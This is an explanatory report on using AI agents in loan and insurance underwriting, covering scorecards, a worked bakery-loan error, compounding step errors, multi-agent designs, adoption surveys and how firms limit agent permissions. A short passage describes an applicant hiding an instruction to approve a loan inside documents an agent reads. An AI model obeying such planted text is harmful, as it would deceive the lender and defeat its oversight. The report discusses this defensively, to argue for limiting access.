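# AI agents in credit and insurance underwriting: accountability, audit and human oversight

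## How lenders and insurers decide, from scorecards to AI agents

Underwriting is deciding whether to lend to or insure an applicant, and on what terms. Lenders estimate how likely the applicant is to repay, while insurers estimate how likely the applicant is to make a claim and how much it would cost. Both have relied on written rules and numerical scores for decades. Some firms are starting to use AI agents, systems that use a language model to choose their own next steps.

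An underwriting decision usually involves an applicant, a credit bureau, a lender or insurer, and a software vendor. The applicant fills in a form and supplies documents. The credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments, sells a report on the applicant. The United States has three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion), and according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), each held records on perhaps 1.5 billion accounts belonging to some 225 million people. The lender or insurer, not the bureau, makes the decision. The vendor often supplies the score, rules or model behind it. In AI policy terms, the vendor is the system's provider and the lender or insurer is its deployer, while a bank that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

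Underwriters assess different things depending on the product. For a mortgage, *The Single-Family Mortgage Industry in the Internet Era* (Pafenberg, 2004) lists the applicant's ability to make the monthly payment, their willingness to pay debts on time, and the value of the house. In insurance, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, separates underwriting in the narrow sense (whether to issue or renew a policy) from rating (what to charge for it). Lenders also set prices by risk, so underwriting in the wider sense covers both the decision to accept an applicant and the price.

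Before credit scores, a loan officer read the file and decided. The Federal Reserve Board calls this a judgmental system. Such systems often set a series of requirements, such as a maximum debt-to-income ratio, and an application that fails one may not be considered further, however strong it is otherwise. Officers also have different experience, so two of them may weigh the same facts differently.

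### The points scorecard

Insurers had a points system well before lenders did. *Credit Programs* (2016), a newsletter from the reinsurer E+S Rück, traces it to October 1919, when Oscar Rogers and Arthur Hunter of New York Life presented a "numerical method" for life insurance. Unfavorable facts about an applicant counted as debits and favorable ones as credits, and the total represented the applicant's risk of death. Credit scoring began in the late 1950s at large retailers and finance companies. By the end of the 1970s most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers used it.

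A credit score ranks applicants by their estimated chance of repaying. To build a scorecard, an analyst takes a sample of past borrowers whose outcomes are known, traditionally including at least 1,500 defaults, and compares those outcomes with the borrowers' records at the start. A statistical method called logistic regression then gives each characteristic a weight. The Federal Reserve Board reports that a typical model uses eight to fifteen characteristics. The analyst divides each characteristic into ranges (for example, using under 50 percent of one's credit limit, 50 to 90 percent, or more) and assigns points to each range. The applicant's score is the sum of these points.

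The points relate to risk through one formula:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repayment)

The odds are the number of borrowers who repay for each one who does not, and ln is the natural logarithm. The factor sets how many points it takes to double the odds, and the offset moves every score up or down by the same amount. The documentation of Toad, a software package for building scorecards, derives both. The factor is the number of points the designer chooses for a doubling of the odds, divided by ln(2). The offset can then be calculated from any one score whose odds the designer has set.

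Suppose a lender wants a score of 600 to mean odds of 30 to 1, and every further 20 points to double the odds. The factor is 20 / ln(2), or 28.85. The offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln(30), or about 501.9. An applicant with odds of 60 to 1 scores 501.9 + 28.85 × ln(60), or 620.

| Score | Odds of repayment | Expected to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 1 in 16 |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 1 in 31 |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1 in 61 |
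| 640 | 120 to 1 | 1 in 121 |

Scorecards use the logarithm of the odds so that points can be added. In a logistic regression each characteristic multiplies the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If people who have nearly used up their credit limits have half the odds of repaying of otherwise similar people who have not, they score 20 points fewer. Adding points also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which a series of pass-or-fail rules would not.

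A score can be interpreted only if its scale is known. Toad's own worked example sets 600 points at odds of 50 to 1, again with the odds doubling every 20 points. An applicant who scores 600 on the scale above would score about 585 on that one. The formula produces only the score, and the lender chooses the cutoff. A lender that accepts everyone who scores 600 or more on the scale above expects one in 31 of its loans to applicants right at the cutoff to go bad. A lender that is willing to take more risk, or charges a higher interest rate, may choose a lower cutoff.

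In the late 1980s, vendors began to sell credit scores based only on credit bureau records, which any lender could buy for any applicant. The best known is the FICO score, named after the Fair Isaac Corporation. Its most common version runs from 300 to 850. According to Fair Isaac figures reported by the Federal Reserve Board, about 40 percent of new accounts had serious repayment problems among borrowers who scored below 520, compared with less than 1 percent among those who scored 760 or more.

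FICO brought credit scoring to car and home insurance in the early 1990s. A credit-based insurance score uses a person's credit file to predict insurance losses rather than repayment. The NAIC (2024) cites FICO's estimate that about 95 percent of car insurers and 85 percent of home insurers use these scores in states that allow them. It adds that most states prohibit insurers from refusing or canceling a policy because of the score alone.

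### Rule engines and automated mortgage underwriting

A rule engine is a program that applies if-then rules written by people. For example, a rule might send a file to an underwriter if the down payment is below a set share of the price. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) traces how mortgage lenders adopted these programs in the 1990s. Countrywide, a large lender, introduced its system, CLUES, in 1993. Its developers had watched expert underwriters make decisions and turned what they saw into rules. The aim was to process more loans per employee without changing who qualified.

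The two systems that came to dominate belonged to Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Freddie Mac piloted Loan Prospector in 1994 and released it in 1995, using new rules drawn from statistics on how past loans had performed. Early versions of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter mostly automated the company's existing manual guidelines, though by 1997 a technical description, *Desktop Underwriter*, presented it as a mix of rules of thumb and statistics. For most ordinary loans, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution". A "caution" loan could still go through, but only after a human underwriter had worked on it. Insurers later built similar rule engines that applied the underwriting manual as code and referred any case the code could not settle to a person.

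The difference between the two mortgage systems allows a rough test of automation's effects. A lender's choice of system probably depended on which company it already sold loans to, not on its customers, so Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could compare early adopters of each within the same ZIP code. Lenders on Loan Prospector made about 10 percent more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income. Automation shortened the average time from application to closing by only about four days. The tool's rules mattered more than its speed, and lenders could not see those rules because Freddie Mac kept the algorithm secret. In 2023 about two-thirds of new US mortgages went through one of the two companies' systems.

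### Machine-learning models

A scorecard gives points for each factor separately and adds them up. A machine-learning model can also account for how one factor changes the importance of another. For example, a high card balance might matter a great deal for a person with a short credit history but hardly at all for one with a long history. XGBoost, a popular method, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones.

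A machine-learning model's output can be converted into a score that looks much like the one a lender's staff used before. In *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025) trained an XGBoost model on 117,022 loans, using credit-bureau data as the inputs. The model's raw output is a decimal between zero and one. To convert this into a familiar score, they sorted nearly 20,000 other loans into 20 groups by raw output, counted the good and bad loans in each group, and fitted a curve from the output to the logarithm of the odds. They then applied the scorecard formula, setting 650 points at odds of 4.7 to 1 and adding 30 points each time the odds doubled.

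Loans that scored close to 650 had actual odds of 6.6 to 1 with a straight line, the usual choice, and 4.3 to 1 with a cubic curve, which was much nearer the target. Sinay and colleagues seem to have checked this on the same loans they had used to fit the curve, so a lender would want to repeat the check on other loans. This is simple and requires only the scores and the outcomes.

### Why these tools were fairly easy to check and to own

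Scorecards, rule engines and machine-learning models work quite differently, but they play the same role in underwriting. Each takes the same fixed list of inputs for every applicant, returns one number or rule result, and doesn't change until someone changes it. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the research center FinRegLab, says that the models lenders use to predict default are generally static, so the same inputs produce the same outputs until developers update them.

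This makes validation a bounded task. The analyst holds back part of the original sample when building the model, then scores it to check whether the model separates good loans from bad ones. A common measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any score, between the percentage of defaulters and the percentage of repayers who fall below that score. If 70 percent of defaulters but only 25 percent of repayers score below 610, and no other score gives a wider gap, the statistic is 45 percentage points. A value of 0 means the score does not separate the two groups at all, and 100 means it separates them perfectly.

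A good validation result holds for the version in use as long as the applicants and the economy stay roughly similar. Regulation B, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule against discrimination in lending, requires that a scoring system be revalidated periodically to count as statistically sound. The official commentary suggests comparing delinquency rates across score bands or checking whether recent applicants have drifted from the population on which the system was validated. Developers typically re-estimate credit-bureau scores every couple of years.

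A fixed version also lets a firm identify who is responsible for it, because somebody built it, somebody approved it on a known date, and somebody has to authorize any change. Banks validate, monitor and document the models they rely on, a practice called model risk management. A firm that buys a model still has these duties. Under Regulation B, a lender may obtain a scoring system from another firm but remains responsible for validating it on its own data once the lender has enough.

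The tools were still opaque and could still be wrong. Lenders using Loan Prospector could test its outputs but could not read its rules. A scoring system also treats an error in a credit report as fact, whereas the Federal Reserve Board points out that a loan officer who reviews the file has some chance of noticing it. People also still had to gather the documents, judge whether a payslip looked genuine and request anything missing.

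### Language models and AI agents

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Its developers fit it to very large collections of writing. To produce an answer, the program picks a next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. It usually picks partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs, and some may be fluent but false. Language models are attractive for underwriting because they can handle a wide range of material. Traditional credit models need structured data such as ratios and payment records, as Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025) observe in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk*, while a language model can also work on free text such as analysts' reports, news stories and executives' comments. According to Quick and colleagues, many financial firms at first used language models only as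 assistants, which drafted or suggested while an employee took the final action.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses its own next steps and uses tools to carry out a task. A tool is any program the agent can call, such as a database query, a calculator, a web search or an existing credit-scoring model. A step is a single action, such as reading a document, querying a database or writing a conclusion. The result of each step goes back into the language model, whose output determines the next step, until the agent finishes or reaches a preset limit. The inputs are therefore no longer fixed in advance, and a scorecard may remain as one of the agent's tools.

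People use the word "agent" loosely, and Quick and colleagues note that some apply it even to advice chatbots that cannot take any action. The insurance industry also distinguishes agents by their ability to act. In *Leveraging Actuarial Guardianship for AI Governance*, Nibbelin reports that Jamie Mills, an actuary at the insurer Allstate, made this distinction at a Casualty Actuarial Society seminar in March 2026. Mills separated systems that generate text or summarize documents from agentic systems, which can take actions such as triggering underwriting steps.

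### Accountability, auditability and oversight

Accountability, auditability and oversight are different things, though people who discuss the control of such systems often run them together. Accountability is about which person or firm has to justify a decision, put it right if it was wrong, and bear the consequences. At the same seminar, Jon Godfread, North Dakota's insurance commissioner, said that in insurance ultimate responsibility lies with the company and its board. Auditability is about what someone can reconstruct afterward. It depends on the audit trail, the stored record of the inputs, the version of the tool, the steps and the result. Oversight is about who can stop, change or reverse a decision.

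A firm can have accountability, auditability or human oversight without having all three. When a loan officer decides on experience, everybody knows who decided and a manager can overrule the decision, but if the officer wrote down only "declined", nobody can reconstruct the reasoning a year later. When a scorecard approves credit cards overnight, an analyst can later recompute the exact score behind any decision, but nobody oversees the decisions as they are made. A mortgage lender using Loan Prospector in 1996 was accountable for its loans and could assign an underwriter to any "caution" file, but it could not work out from its own records why the system had returned "caution", because Freddie Mac held the algorithm.

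## What an agent does with an application, and what that changes

A run is one pass through an application, from opening the file to producing a result. A scorecard's run is a single calculation, while an agent's may have a dozen steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones.

### The bakery loan

In an invented example, a bakery asks a lender for $80,000. Payments of principal and interest, known as debt service, would be $20,000 a year, roughly what a five-year loan at 9 percent would cost. Under the lender's policy, the bakery's yearly cash flow (the money left after it pays its regular costs) must be at least 1.25 times debt service, or $25,000.

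The bakery bought an oven that year for $4,000. It will not buy another one next year, so a careful underwriter would leave the oven out of the regular costs. The bakery's true cash flow is then $27,000 and the ratio is 1.35, so the lender should approve the loan. The agent treats the oven as a yearly cost, gets a ratio of 1.15 and declines.

| | Correct | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow before the oven | $27,000 | $27,000 |
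| Oven counted as a yearly cost | $0 | $4,000 |
| Cash flow used | $27,000 | $23,000 |
| Yearly debt service | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Ratio (policy minimum 1.25) | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| Result | Approve | Decline |

The mistake changes the result because the bakery is close to the cutoff for approval. If its true cash flow were $32,000, the same mistake would lower the figure to $28,000, a ratio of 1.40, and the bakery would still get its loan.

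### The run, step by step

Firms divide up the work in different ways. A plausible run for the bakery has twelve steps.

| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Intake | 1. Read the application form. 2. Check for missing documents and ask for them. |
| Reading documents | 3. Extract the payments from a year of bank statements. 4. Sort them into income, regular costs and one-off items. 5. Add up the cash flow. |
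| Choosing further data | 6. Fetch the tax return and compare its sales figure with the statements. |
| Calling a score | 7. Request the owner's credit score. |
| Applying policy | 8. Find the rule for this type of loan. 9. Compute the ratio and compare it with the minimum. |
| Writing a memo | 10. Set out the case for the file. |
| Deciding or recommending | 11. Approve, decline or refer to a person. |
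| Notifying | 12. Write to the applicant. |

Intake is mostly clerical, so it is a natural place to start using agents. Davis (2026), in *Submission intake is insurance transformation's biggest headache*, reports that insurance leaders see the first benefits of AI in document intake, though it still stalls in places.

The error with the oven payment occurs at step 4. Bank statements have no standard format, and a line recording $4,000 paid to a kitchen supplier does not show whether the payment will recur. The agent has to infer that from the description, the amount and the rest of the year's payments. An underwriter would do the same or phone the owner.

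At step 6 the agent chooses what else to look at, such as the tax return or a business register, or decides that it has enough information. The credit score at step 7 is the same number a loan officer would have received. Quick and colleagues describe lenders and insurers using agents for separate tasks, a conventional model for the main prediction and employees for the final decision, though the mix varies a great deal.

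At step 9, the agent correctly divides $23,000 by $20,000 to get 1.15. Each later step is also correct given what came before it. The memo at step 10 reports a ratio below the minimum, the decision follows the policy, and the letter matches the decision. Someone who read only the memo would find nothing odd in it unless it listed the oven.

An insurer's agent follows much the same path with a submission, the package of documents that a business or its broker sends to ask for cover. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented shop, Maple Street Market, that wants a business owner policy, a common package of property and liability cover for small firms. The insurer's guidebook accepts specialty groceries only if the grocery area is under 5,000 square feet. The application does not give the area,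 but property records show that the shop leases 8,000 square feet, and a public description puts the grocery at one-third of the premises. The grocery area is therefore about 2,667 square feet, and the shop qualifies if it meets the other conditions.

An agent that compared all 8,000 square feet with the limit would turn the shop away. As in the oven mistake, the figure is accurate but the agent has put it in the wrong place. If no source gave the size of the grocery area, the agent should refer the submission to a person.

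### How this differs from a score

Unlike a scorecard, which uses a fixed list of facts, an agent chooses its evidence as it works through an application. Two bakeries with identical finances could get different answers because the agent opened the tax return for one and stopped at the bank statements for the other. This freedom is useful because an unusual application may need a document that most don't. But to check whether it treated the two bakeries alike, a lender has to compare what the agent looked at as well as what it concluded.

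The agent also extracts figures from documents, a job people used to do before the scorecard ran. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this for mortgages. The researchers, some of whom work at the mortgage technology firm Tidalwave, generated artificial bank statements from the statistics of 300 real ones. They then asked the models 47 questions of the kind loan officers put to a chatbot, such as which deposits count as large. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8 percent on a measure that penalizes both listing wrong transactions and missing correct ones. The score rose to 83.6 percent when the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence in each transaction and kept only those with the top rating. Newer models may do better.

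Toles and colleagues then reviewed 36 of Gemini's wrong answers by hand. In twelve, the model had misclassified a transaction from its description, and in ten it had wrongly accepted figures that did not match the application. Eight came from a lack of domain knowledge, such as treating every wire transfer as international. In four, the model had misread the question. One of these closely resembles the case of the bakery's oven, because the model listed a one-time housing payment as recurring on the grounds that it might recur.

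An agent that reads text also sees details that a scorecard never receives, such as the names on transfers. When Toles and colleagues asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin, the models picked out transfers from English names 15.7 percent of the time and otherwise identical transfers from non-English names 74.0 percent of the time.

Two runs on the same file may also differ by chance, so the bakery might get its loan on a second try. A firm has to measure how much the results vary. Developers can turn the randomness down, as Richardson and colleagues did. In MortarBench, though, most mistakes were not random. Each question came with two sets of documents, and Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to answer wrongly on the second set after a wrong answer on the first as after a right one. For the other models, the figure ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. A model that misinterprets "recurring"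 will make the same mistake on one bakery after another.

Unlike a fixed scorecard, an agent depends on a prompt (the written instructions it receives with each task) and on a language model that usually belongs to another company. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63 percent of the financial firms it surveyed run internal workflows on outside models. A change to either the prompt or the model can change the results. If the lender adds a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to treat payments to equipment suppliers as one-off purchases, the agent will handle the oven correctly, but it will also remove a real cost from the accounts of the next bakery, which leases its mixers by the month from the same supplier. A new version of the vendor's model could also change which costs the agent treats as recurring,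 even if nobody at the lender has edited anything.

Finally, a score doesn't affect the applicant until someone uses it, but an agent can itself request documents from the bakery, pull the owner's credit report or mail the refusal. If an employee spots the oven the next morning and corrects the spreadsheet, the refusal will already have been mailed. Some actions would affect every later applicant. Quick and colleagues list agents that trigger updates to underwriting and pricing models among the uses that interest lenders and insurers.

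### How small errors add up

Suppose each of the twelve steps comes out right 98 percent of the time, and that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all twelve are right is

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

More than one run in five would then contain at least one mistake, even though each step looks reliable. Other rates give the following results.

| Each step right | All twelve steps right |
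|---|---|
| 95% | 54% |
| 98% | 78% |
| 99% | 89% |
| 99.6% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

This is also why good results on each step do not show that the whole process works well. If nothing catches errors along the way, a lender that wants 95 percent of its runs to be free of mistakes needs each step to be right about 99.6 percent of the time.

The 78 percent is the share of clean runs, those with no mistakes. The share of correct decisions will usually be higher, because many mistakes do not change the outcome, as with the bakery that has $32,000 to spare. Mistakes may also fall on the same files. If all twelve steps failed on the same difficult 2 percent of applications, 98 percent of runs would be clean. If no run ever had more than one mistake, the figure would fall only to 76 percent, so independent mistakes are close to the worst case for a given error rate.

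Later checks can reduce errors further. If a check catches and corrects four out of five mistakes at each step, the error rate per step falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, and 95 percent of runs have no errors. For the bakery, a simple check could flag any large payment that appears only once in twelve months of statements. Having the same model read the statements again would help much less, given how often errors recurred in MortarBench. A check can also introduce an error by changing a figure that was right.

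### Splitting the work among several agents

Some developers build the checks in by giving different steps to different agents. Richardson and colleagues tested a design with three agents. The first sorts applications into acceptable, unacceptable and unclear. The second works out what information is missing from the unclear ones and looks for it in the guidebook or outside data. The third checks any calculation that combines several facts, such as the size of the grocery area, and passes the case back to the first. If the facts cannot settle the case, it goes to a person.

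The test used 635 artificial applications from 127 types of business and a 143-page guidebook written by a language model. People reviewed the expected answers. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a single call to the model got 77.6 percent of decisions right, and the three agents got 86.5 percent. Giving the single call the relevant guidebook passages did not help, at 76.9 percent. The biggest gain came in cases where a decisive fact was missing and no source could supply it. The single call got 56.7 percent of these right and the three agents got 84.3 percent, mainly because the agents referred more of them instead of guessing.

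With the extra steps, accuracy on plain violations of a single rule fell from 84.3 to 81.9 percent, and the average time per application rose from 1.64 to 4.72 seconds. Only 127 of the 635 test applications should be accepted, the same as the number of straightforward compliant ones, so the harder cases all seem to end in rejection or referral. A model that turned applicants down when in doubt would do well on those cases. The test therefore seems to lack files where careful work leads to approval, which are the ones a lender facing the bakery's oven problem would most want to test.

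*MASCA* (Multi-Agent System for Credit Assessment; Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) divided the work much more finely, along the lines of a credit department. In its first layer, one agent cleans and checks the applicant's data, another writes a profile of the applicant, and a third computes measures such as debt relative to income. In the second layer, a risk team has separate agents for credit history, income and debts, while another agent looks for reasons to lend. A further agent then weighs the risks against the rewards, and a last one approves or rejects the application.

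The main test used 200 applicants from a well-known German credit dataset, which lists 20 facts about each person and labels them a good or bad risk. The researchers compared the full system with simpler arrangements of the same models.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked once | 45.5% |
| One GPT-4o agent doing every job | 42.5% |
| Several agents, all on one level | 46% |
| Several agents in two layers | 53.8% |
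| Full MASCA, GPT-4o throughout | 51% |
| Full MASCA, GPT-4o and o3-mini combined | 60% |

The combined system beat a single GPT-4o prompt by 14.5 points (the paper's text gives 15.5). Both the layers and the mix of two models seem to have helped.

Sixty percent is still a poor result. The paper's figures imply that 132 of the 200 applicants were good risks, so a lender that approved everybody would have scored 66 percent, and that MASCA approved 58 of the 68 bad risks. On a second set of 2,690 loans, MASCA scored 66.7 percent and GPT-4o alone scored 60.5 percent, but approving everybody would have scored about 81 percent, the share of applicants who were good risks. In a separate check, the researchers changed the stated gender of 115 applicants from male to female, left everything else the same, and found that 14 decisions changed.

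The models in MASCA are old, and stronger ones might do much better. Its agents also started from the same kind of fixed list that a scorecard uses, so the test did not cover reading bank statements or choosing what to look up. Someone deciding whether to buy such a system has reason to ask what it was compared with, because a system that does better than a single call to the same model may still do worse than an ordinary scorecard, or than no screening at all.

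### How far agents decide in 2026

Agents are common in finance, but on the available evidence they mostly prepare files for people. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which surveyed 352 financial firms alongside vendors and regulators, reported in April 2026 that 52 percent of the firms were adopting agentic AI, with 29 percent still piloting it and 23 percent further along. Adoption was 57 percent among financial technology companies and 45 percent among traditional institutions.

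These figures cover agents anywhere in the business, including software development and customer service. In credit risk and underwriting, 54 percent of surveyed firms had at least a pilot of some kind of AI, including older machine learning. Outside software development and fraud detection, most uses of AI had not reached full deployment. The share of lenders that let an agent approve or decline loans without a person must therefore be well below the 52 percent headline figure.

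Business lenders describe agents mainly as a way to get through paperwork faster. First Internet Bank uses them in compliance reviews of applicants for loans backed by the US Small Business Administration. The reviews used to take eight to ten hours and now take less than one, according to *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026), an article from the payments news site PYMNTS. In a pilot, Customers Bank in Pennsylvania closed commercial loans in seven days, compared with the 30 to 60 days it says they normally take, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026). These results measure speed and don't show whether the banks made better or worse decisions.

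Insurers appear more cautious still. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries about generative AI, which produces text and other content. Nearly two-thirds were using it, mostly as a proof of concept and mostly for internal work, such as pulling data from medical reports or assisting underwriters. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), only 84 of the 957 uses that insurers reported were agentic. Of those, 49 dealt with customers and 35 were back-office tasks. Insurers expected agents to spread in underwriting over the following three to five years. In *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, Mitton and Smith (2026), from another law firm, interpret the results to mean that insurers had little appetite for letting agents act freely and treated human involvement as a core principle.

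Answers to the EIOPA (2025) survey were due by July 15, 2025, so they are older than the publication date suggests, and use has probably grown since. *Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 350 senior commercial underwriters in the United States and Britain, which still points to administrative work. Among those who used AI, 51 percent said its greatest contribution was saving time on manual administration, and 21 percent said it had improved the quality of their decisions. A separate research firm carried out the survey, but hyperexponential, which sells underwriting software, published it. A vendor has little reason to play down what AI does for decisions, so the 21 percent figure is somewhat easier to believe.

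An agent that only prepares the file can still strongly influence the decision. If a loan officer at the bakery's lender makes the final decision from the agent's memo, the officer starts from $23,000 and a ratio of 1.15. Banks now let AI score business borrowers and draft the loan memos that bankers discuss. They often do so without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026).

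## Deciding what the agent may do

Before deploying an agent, a lender or insurer must decide which steps the agent may take and which results take effect without a person's approval. For every agent, even one that only drafts memos, it must record these decisions in a permitted use, a written statement of what the agent may do, which data and tools it may use, and when it must stop or hand over.

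### Writing the permitted use

In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners an outline for documenting what an AI agent may do. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what the agent is and isn't for, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may use, which actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may do so before deployment and again after any material change.

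The bakery's lender might write the following.

| Question | Permitted use |
|---|---|
| What is the agent for? | Loans of up to $100,000 to businesses at least two years old |
| What is it not for? | Start-ups, troubled loans, changes to the credit policy |
| Who may start it? | A loan officer or the online application form |
| What may it read? | The application, bank statements, tax returns, the business register and the owner's credit report |
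| What may it do? | Request missing documents, call the credit score, compute the ratio and draft a memo |
| What may it not do? | Mail a decision, release money or edit a source document |
| When must it hand over? | A document looks altered, two sources disagree on sales by more than 5 percent, or a doubtful cost would change the result |

The conditions for handing over should be specific enough to test. "Refer unusual applications" leaves the language model to work out what is unusual, whereas a short calculation can settle whether a doubtful cost would change the result. Let C be the yearly cash flow without the doubtful cost, u the cost itself, and M the minimum cash flow under the policy. The cost changes the result when

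C − u < M ≤ C

For the bakery, C is $27,000, u is $4,000 for the oven and M is $25,000, so the agent must hand the file to a person. If C were $32,000, the oven could not change the result, so nobody would need to decide how to treat it.

This rule works only if something marks the oven as doubtful. An agent that confidently sorts it as a regular cost would never apply the test. Ordinary code could instead list every payment above, say, $1,000 to a payee that appears only once in the year, and run the test on each. Several small costs can matter together, so the code should also test their total.

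A limit in the prompt is weaker than a limit in the software. If an agent is instructed not to mail refusals but has a login to the mailing system, the limit holds only as long as the model follows the instruction. Without the login, the agent cannot mail anything. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC suggests treating an agent's permissions and tools as part of the bank's attack surface, the set of points an intruder could exploit. An applicant can put an instruction to approve the loan in the documents the agent reads. An agent that followed it could do much less damage with read-only access.

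Limiting the data an agent sees also involves trade-offs. The models in MortarBench treated transfers differently depending on the sender's name, so a lender might hide names before the agent reads a bank statement. But hiding business names too would remove the words "kitchen supplier", the agent's best clue about the oven. The lender could hide only people's names, though a sole trader's business often carries the owner's name.

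### Grading the use

An agent's freedom should depend mainly on the consequences of a wrong decision, how easily someone can reverse it, and how much the agent chooses and does by itself. The OCC's factors also include the sensitivity of the data, how well the bank can explain the result, and which other systems depend on it.

A decision can have very different consequences for the applicant and the firm. If the lender wrongly refuses the bakery, it gives up about $20,000 of interest over five years, before its own costs. If it wrongly approves a weak business, it could lose much of the $80,000. A lender that considered only its own losses would therefore treat wrong refusals as less serious than wrong approvals, even though a refused bakery might have to cancel its plans. Wrong refusals are also harder to detect, because a business that didn't get the loan can't show that it would have repaid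 it.

How easily a lender can reverse a decision depends on timing. It can freely withdraw a refusal until the letter goes out, but afterward it can correct a mistaken one only if somebody notices the mistake and the applicant still wants the loan. An approval becomes hard to undo once the lender has paid out the money. A firm can make decisions easier to reverse quite cheaply, for example by holding refusal letters for one working day while an employee checks a sample.

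Autonomy differs from consequence and reversibility because the firm chooses it. A lender cannot make an $80,000 loan matter less to a bakery, but it can remove the agent's access to the mailing system. So it makes sense to grade consequence and reversibility first, then allow only as much autonomy as they justify. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

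The number of applications also matters, because agents tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose a lender receives 5,000 applications a year, and one in fifty comes from a sound business that would fall below the cutoff if a one-off purchase were counted as a yearly cost. An agent that always made this error would wrongly refuse 100 businesses a year. Each refusal would look like an isolated judgment call to the officer who saw it.

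### Four levels

With the grade in hand, a firm can choose among four levels of delegation.

| Level | The agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the file | Gathers documents and extracts figures, without a conclusion | Judge and decide every case |
| Recommend | Also proposes a decision, with reasons | Approve, change or reject each proposal |
| Decide within limits | Decides cases that meet set conditions and refers the rest | Decide the referred cases and monitor the others |
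| Decide all cases | Decides everything | Monitor and can intervene |

When an agent only recommends, a person approves each output before it takes effect, which is called human-in-the-loop oversight. When an agent decides all cases, a person monitors it as it acts and can intervene, which is called human-on-the-loop oversight. An agent that decides within limits is subject to one or the other, depending on the case.

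Just preparing the file can save a great deal of time. First Internet Bank's faster compliance reviews are an example. An officer who receives figures without a verdict also has to form their own opinion. But the file would still contain the oven mistake, so it should show how the agent classified each large payment.

An agent that recommends a decision also applies the policy and records its reasons. Each time an officer overrules it, somebody can check who was right, which gives the lender evidence of how well the agent performs. After several hundred cases, the lender may know that the agent handles applications from restaurants well and those from farms badly. The risk is that officers get used to approving whatever the agent recommends.

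Deciding within limits resembles how lenders used Loan Prospector, which left only the "caution" loans to an underwriter. Its main advantage is that people spend their time on the difficult cases. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a month, 700 clear and 300 borderline. The agent misjudges 2 percent of the clear ones and 15 percent of the borderline ones. An officer takes 20 minutes to review a file and catches two-thirds of the mistakes.

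| Level | Hours of review | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decide all cases | 0 | 59 |
| Decide within limits | 100 | 29 |
| Recommend | 333 | 20 |

Reviewing the borderline files takes 100 hours and prevents 30 wrong decisions, or one for every 3.3 hours. Reviewing the clear files takes another 233 hours and prevents about nine more, or one for every 25 hours. The extra review may be worthwhile for $80,000 loans but is hard to justify for small card limits. An officer who reads 1,000 mostly correct files may also catch a smaller share of mistakes than one who reads 300 difficult ones. If so, recommending would do worse than the table suggests.

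The calculation assumes that the limits correctly separate clear files from borderline ones. If 100 borderline files were classed as clear, wrong decisions would rise from 29 to 39. A lender therefore needs to test the rule that sorts the files as carefully as it tests the agent's decisions.

Letting the agent decide all cases gives applicants an immediate answer. For a $200 increase in a card limit or a week of travel insurance, that speed may matter more than preventing the occasional mistake. But the agent then can't refer a case that no source can settle, so it has to guess or refuse, and refusing would hurt applicants with incomplete records most. The biggest gain in the test by Richardson and colleagues came mainly from referring such cases.

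### Grading the bakery loan and a shop's insurance

The bakery loan and Maple Street Market's application for a business owner policy would get different grades.

| | Bakery loan | Shop's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | High. The business may depend on the $80,000, and the lender could lose much of it | Moderate. The shop can try other insurers, and the insurer might cover a risk its guidebook excludes |
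| Reversibility | Low once the money or the refusal letter has gone out | Moderate. An insurer can often cancel a new policy early, but owes any covered claim from before then |
| Autonomy needed | High. The agent chooses documents and interprets payments | Moderate. The agent chooses outside sources but applies a fixed guidebook |
| Starting level | Recommend | Decide within limits |

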